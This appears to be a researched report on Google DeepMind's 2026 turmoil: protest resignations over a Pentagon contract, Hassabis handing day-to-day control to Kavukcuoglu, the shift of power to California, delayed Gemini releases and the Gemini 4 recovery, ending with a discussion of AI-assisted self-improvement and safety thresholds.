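Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* is the fullest inside account. He made his case to Jeff Dean over lunch and drew up a framework that he says was never evaluated. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and then the company quietly signed. Turner is a critic describing an argument he lost, and readers have only his version of the private conversations. But he wrote under his own name about events he took part in, which makes his essay more reliable than much of the anonymous reporting about the lab.

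The word "cave" refers to the pressure already on Anthropic, which had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Dean, Google's most senior scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, by Turner's account, but Google still signed its own agreement with the Pentagon.

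More people left over the following months. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in June, calling the decision "unavoidable". In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind. Biddle (2026) stressed in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to current military contracts, not to a speculative AI apocalypse. The BBC spoke that month to several workers who had recently resigned from the lab or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). These reports overlap and don't give a reliable total of departures.

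### The argument over defence work

Google's case starts from the view that democracies need strong AI and that somebody has to supply it. Turner, discussing Hassabis's response to the deal in his essay, describes an appeal to "work with Western democracies" and "beat China". Another point in Google's favour is that voters can remove a government that misuses its army, but not a technology company that decides which weapons the army may have. A refusal by Google alone would also probably have made little difference to what the military could do, since eight companies are on the Pentagon's list. Google also says that it applies oversight to its public-sector work.

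Turner does not reject all cooperation. He says Google can help democracies compete with China without giving in to every demand from the Trump administration. The disagreement is therefore mostly about conditions, and Anthropic's experience gives each side an argument. It supports Google's managers because asking for conditions led the government to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic's experience also supports the staff, because a government that punishes a supplier for asking about mass surveillance gives other suppliers a reason to want a written answer on that subject.

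Secrecy strengthens the objection, because few people at Google, and nobody outside the company and the government, can see how soldiers or analysts use a model on a classified network. Oversight of that work may be good, but the public would have no way to check that it is.

According to Turner, Hassabis reassured staff that the AI Principles "haven't changed". They may not have changed since February 2025, but they cannot be the same as in earlier years, when they still ruled out weapons. Turner also objects to "building a world-reshaping technology on personal trust". That trust depended heavily on Hassabis, who stopped running the lab four months after Google signed.

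## The leadership change of August 2026

Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) published the messages they had sent to staff that day. Hassabis became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he remained head of Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took daily control as senior vice-president. He reports to Pichai and is responsible for the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Nobody succeeded Hassabis as chief executive. Three of the lab's engineers saw this as a loss of independence, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026).

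Jeff Dean left Google the same day after 27 years. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Dean and several colleagues were starting Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is an investor and will supply computing power. According to Axios, Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company, the founders could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

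Pichai's memo named only Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat as leaving. The startup's website also listed Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals as founders, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*. Vinyals was a significant omission because he, like Dean, was a technical co-lead of Gemini. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% that day.

### Missed dates and lost researchers

Google had been ahead only months earlier. In early 2026 its Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of AI models, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In May, Google presented its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and by August it had released only smaller models.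 Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that the best of these ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

Coding was the main weakness. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, a report for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) put Google roughly six months behind the leaders. Citing two unnamed people, Cai (2026) wrote in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report of 12 August, that Google had delayed its flagship by two months because internal tests showed it trailing in coding and other areas. A Google spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and in agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

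All the explanations for the weakness come from unnamed people. One engineer told Nolan that Google went wrong in the summer of 2025, when it was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Reuters' *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*, another version of Cai's story, added that coding had received too few resources because computing power was short and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. Four people also blamed Google's bureaucracy for slow releases. Company sources told Axios that low morale contributed to the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, though delays also lower morale.

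In one week in June, Google lost two of its best-known researchers. Noam Shazeer, a Gemini co-lead and one of the inventors of the transformer, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Limited access to TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, frustrated many researchers, according to a CNBC report cited in The Decoder's *DeepMind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. Google Cloud sells access to the same chips to Anthropic, a competitor.

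Investors were worried too. Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026, mostly to support AI, and its free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004.

### The FT's account

The FT's article about the reshuffle drew on 12 people familiar with Google, including current and former employees, according to a summary by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *外媒：谷歌人事大调整旨在权力转移 AI控制权交还创始人布林* (2026). They said Google had planned the change for months and was moving control of its AI work from London to California. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View the year before and now had the desk next to Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Brin had largely withdrawn from daily business, but he became one of the most influential voices on Google's AI strategy after ChatGPT appeared.

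Several people who knew the thinking inside Google told the FT that senior executives were disappointed that Hassabis paid so little attention to commercial needs. His decision to make AlphaFold free had been one source of tension.

According to *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, by the Chinese financial journalist 鲍, the FT's article also cited a person close to Google who denied there was tension and pointed out that Hassabis had led the first release of Gemini. A friend described Hassabis as relieved.

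The FT article's twelve sources are far more than the two the paper's code requires for contentious allegations, but that number covers the whole article, and the summaries do not say how many sources support each claim. Cai's report for Reuters is easier to weigh because it usually gives that number. Cai interviewed seven people, and some of the most striking details came from only one of them.

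| Question | FT | Google and Hassabis | Albergotti, Semafor | Cai, Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did Hassabis hand over Gemini? | During the months before August | It had been in Kavukcuoglu's hands "for a while" | Over at least a year | He stepped back soon after the 2023 launch; Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year |
| Why did he change jobs? | Executives were frustrated with him, and Google wanted to move faster | To concentrate on AGI and science | He got little satisfaction from being a technology executive | Google wanted to regain the lead in AI models |
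| Did control move to California? | Yes | Google disputes it | No detail | Yes, and the lab lost autonomy |
| What was Brin's part? | A leading voice on strategy | Neither memo mentions him | No detail | He pressed staff to concentrate on Gemini, and backed Kavukcuoglu |

### Did Hassabis choose to go?

The accounts agree that Kavukcuoglu was already running much of Gemini before August. Five people told Cai so, and the two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who spoke to Albergotti described a similar handover. The claim no longer depends on these anonymous sources, because Hassabis's memo and a statement by Kavukcuoglu support it. In November, Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that Hassabis's attention had turned from frontier language models to other subjects, according to *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) by Cailian Press (财联社), a Chinese financial news service.

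It is less clear how early Hassabis stepped back. Two of Cai's sources said it happened shortly after the first Gemini release in 2023, which would mean he led the lab for more than two years without closely managing its most important product. One engineer told Nolan that Brin was far more visible than Hassabis around the Gemini team. Google's spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

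Hassabis wrote to staff that AGI was close at hand and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role. Albergotti's sources said nobody had forced Hassabis out. Albergotti had interviewed Hassabis in June and found him uninterested in talking about Google's AI products, which fits the sources' account.

The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* relayed a less friendly version from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In her account, Hassabis had demanded and won more control after the trouble with Gemini's image generator in 2024. People close to DeepMind now suspected that he had fallen out with other leaders and that Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred him. The Next Web called this informed speculation, which seems right.

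The FT's and Semafor's accounts are compatible, since Hassabis may have wanted to stop managing a product business while senior executives wanted somebody else to manage it. People familiar with his thinking are good sources on whether he was happy, but they may know less about what Pichai and Brin wanted, and they have a reason to present his exit as voluntary. The FT's sources were better placed to describe the executives' frustration, but that frustration does not establish that anybody forced him to leave. None of the accounts describes anyone asking him to step down.

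Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Google did not attribute the leadership change to the missed release dates. But Pichai came close to acknowledging them when he wrote that the lab was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve".

### AlphaFold and the commercial complaint

The claim that AlphaFold's free release caused friction rests on unnamed sources, and nobody outside Google can check who objected, when, or how strongly. It is publicly known that DeepMind gave scientists free access to more than 200 million predicted protein structures, which brought the company prestige but little direct revenue.

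Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that, after the FT's July story on the break-up, a spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. If so, the lab was already moving people off the project while Hassabis was in charge, and the break-up is poor evidence of a change imposed in August. Outside scientists did not see the break-up as a defeat for research. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

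Hassabis's allies at Google had already told Reuters for its 2025 special report that he neither neglected the business nor focused too much on long-term science. They have a reasonable case. Gemini 3 briefly put Google in front in November 2025, and the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by the time he stepped aside. Isomorphic Labs is trying to earn money from work that grew out of AlphaFold. Hassabis argued in an interview with Fortune that the company needed commercial success to keep offering resources like AlphaFold for free.

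But the 2025 Reuters report also covered the times Hassabis had worked against Google's profits, and one person with direct knowledge later told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu, not Hassabis, had been the lab's main contact with Google Cloud even before Kavukcuoglu moved to California. On this evidence, "neglected" is too strong. Hassabis seems to have accepted that the lab had to make money but to have left much of that work to Kavukcuoglu, which may have annoyed executives who wanted the head of the lab to do it himself.

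### London, California and Sergey Brin

Google's spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View, that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

Yet a spokesperson also told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu, who works in Mountain View and reports to Pichai, would have the final say over major decisions. London may keep its researchers and a good deal of freedom, but the FT's central claim holds up well because, by Google's own account, the person with final authority is in California.

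*Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, adds a practical reason for the move. Researchers had stayed on separate continents after the 2023 merger, which complicated decisions and frustrated people on both sides. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important part of the coding work, has also moved from Britain to California. Bloomberg dated Kavukcuoglu's move to 2026, whereas the FT and Reuters put it in 2025. The earlier date would make the August announcement look more like the last step of a long process.

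Staff in London had other reasons to worry. At a meeting the day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that daily work would stay the same but that several nontechnical teams would move into Google's corporate structure, according to two of Cai's sources. Some of the leaders who had just left had given their teams unusual freedom to do research unrelated to Gemini, and Google had not said what would happen to those teams. A group of London employees had begun campaigning for union recognition in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. Nolan reported that employees feared American managers would be less accommodating.

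At an event in June, Brin said of Kavukcuoglu, "I poke and prod him and the team". He admitted to being a little disruptive, but said that Kavukcuoglu organised the groups and got them to deliver. His remarks support the FT's description of him as an influential founder without a formal post.

Fewer sources support the more specific claims about Brin. Two people told Cai that he had urged important staff to commit fully to Gemini. Only one described an April town hall meeting where he told hundreds of employees that the lab must move faster, and only one said that he had backed Kavukcuoglu. Google declined to answer questions about his involvement. King of Computer Media's *Google AI leadership shake-up* (2026), a summary of the FT's article, added the claim that Brin would directly oversee Gemini's development. Pichai's memo gave that job to Kavukcuoglu, and Brin's own account suggests the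 same.

### Gemini 4

Some people took the reshuffle as a sign that Google was finished as a leading developer. According to 财联社, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of regaining the lead. Gemini researchers pinned the report to their desks, and by late November they were demanding a retraction.

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 13 October and 18 November. Carbon is for hard problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen is for speed, and Neon is in between. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* lists two more releases on 2 December, Gemini 4 Live for spoken conversation and a live translation model for more than 70 languages.

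The FT published an interview with Kavukcuoglu on 29 November. He told the paper that Google was back in the leading group, according to a South Korean newspaper report by 이 (2026), *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*. Independent tests broadly support him. Google had ranked behind Meta in August, but Carbon passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Neon did slightly better than Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. Anthropic and OpenAI had also released new models by then, and OpenAI's took second place on the firm's index. Cailian Press described Google as a strong challenger to the leader, Anthropic.

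It is harder to tell whether Google has fixed its weakness in coding, because an overall index can rise even if coding has not improved. Kavukcuoglu said Neon had set records for daily use in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and in the Gemini app, but declined to give user numbers.

The reorganisation cannot have produced most of this. Lundy reported in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* that Google was already training Gemini 4 in July, when it first mentioned the model to investors. Kavukcuoglu traced the recovery to decisions made six or seven months before the interview, which puts them in April or May, when Dean and Vinyals were still co-leads of Gemini and Hassabis was chief executive. The new arrangement might have helped with the later stages, such as further training, testing and deciding when to release. One of Cai's sources said cloud executives also expected Kavukcuoglu's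 appointment to ease disputes over chips, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

Kavukcuoglu had overseen the models for more than a year, so Gemini 4 is better evidence about his leadership than about his promotion. He was also in charge when Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its dates, so it would be inconsistent to blame Hassabis for the delay and credit Kavukcuoglu with the recovery. It will be fairer to judge the August changes by models that Google began planning after them, and by whether the researchers who stayed in London continue to do work unrelated to Gemini.

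Kavukcuoglu gave the FT a different explanation for the faster releases. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor. He also said that Google would not remove human oversight, because of the danger of losing control. One of Cai's sources had said in August that Brin was steering resources towards this kind of work, and the interview makes that single-source claim more believable.

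His explanation is hard to reconcile with Google's safety report on Argon, in which assessors found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. Both may be true, because AI that writes and debugs code can shorten the time between releases without speeding up every part of research, and the assessors wrote before the last three models came out. But substantial acceleration of AI research is one of the thresholds in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. If self-improvement contributed as much to Gemini 4 as Kavukcuoglu suggested, Google should be able to explain how far below that threshold the newer models are.
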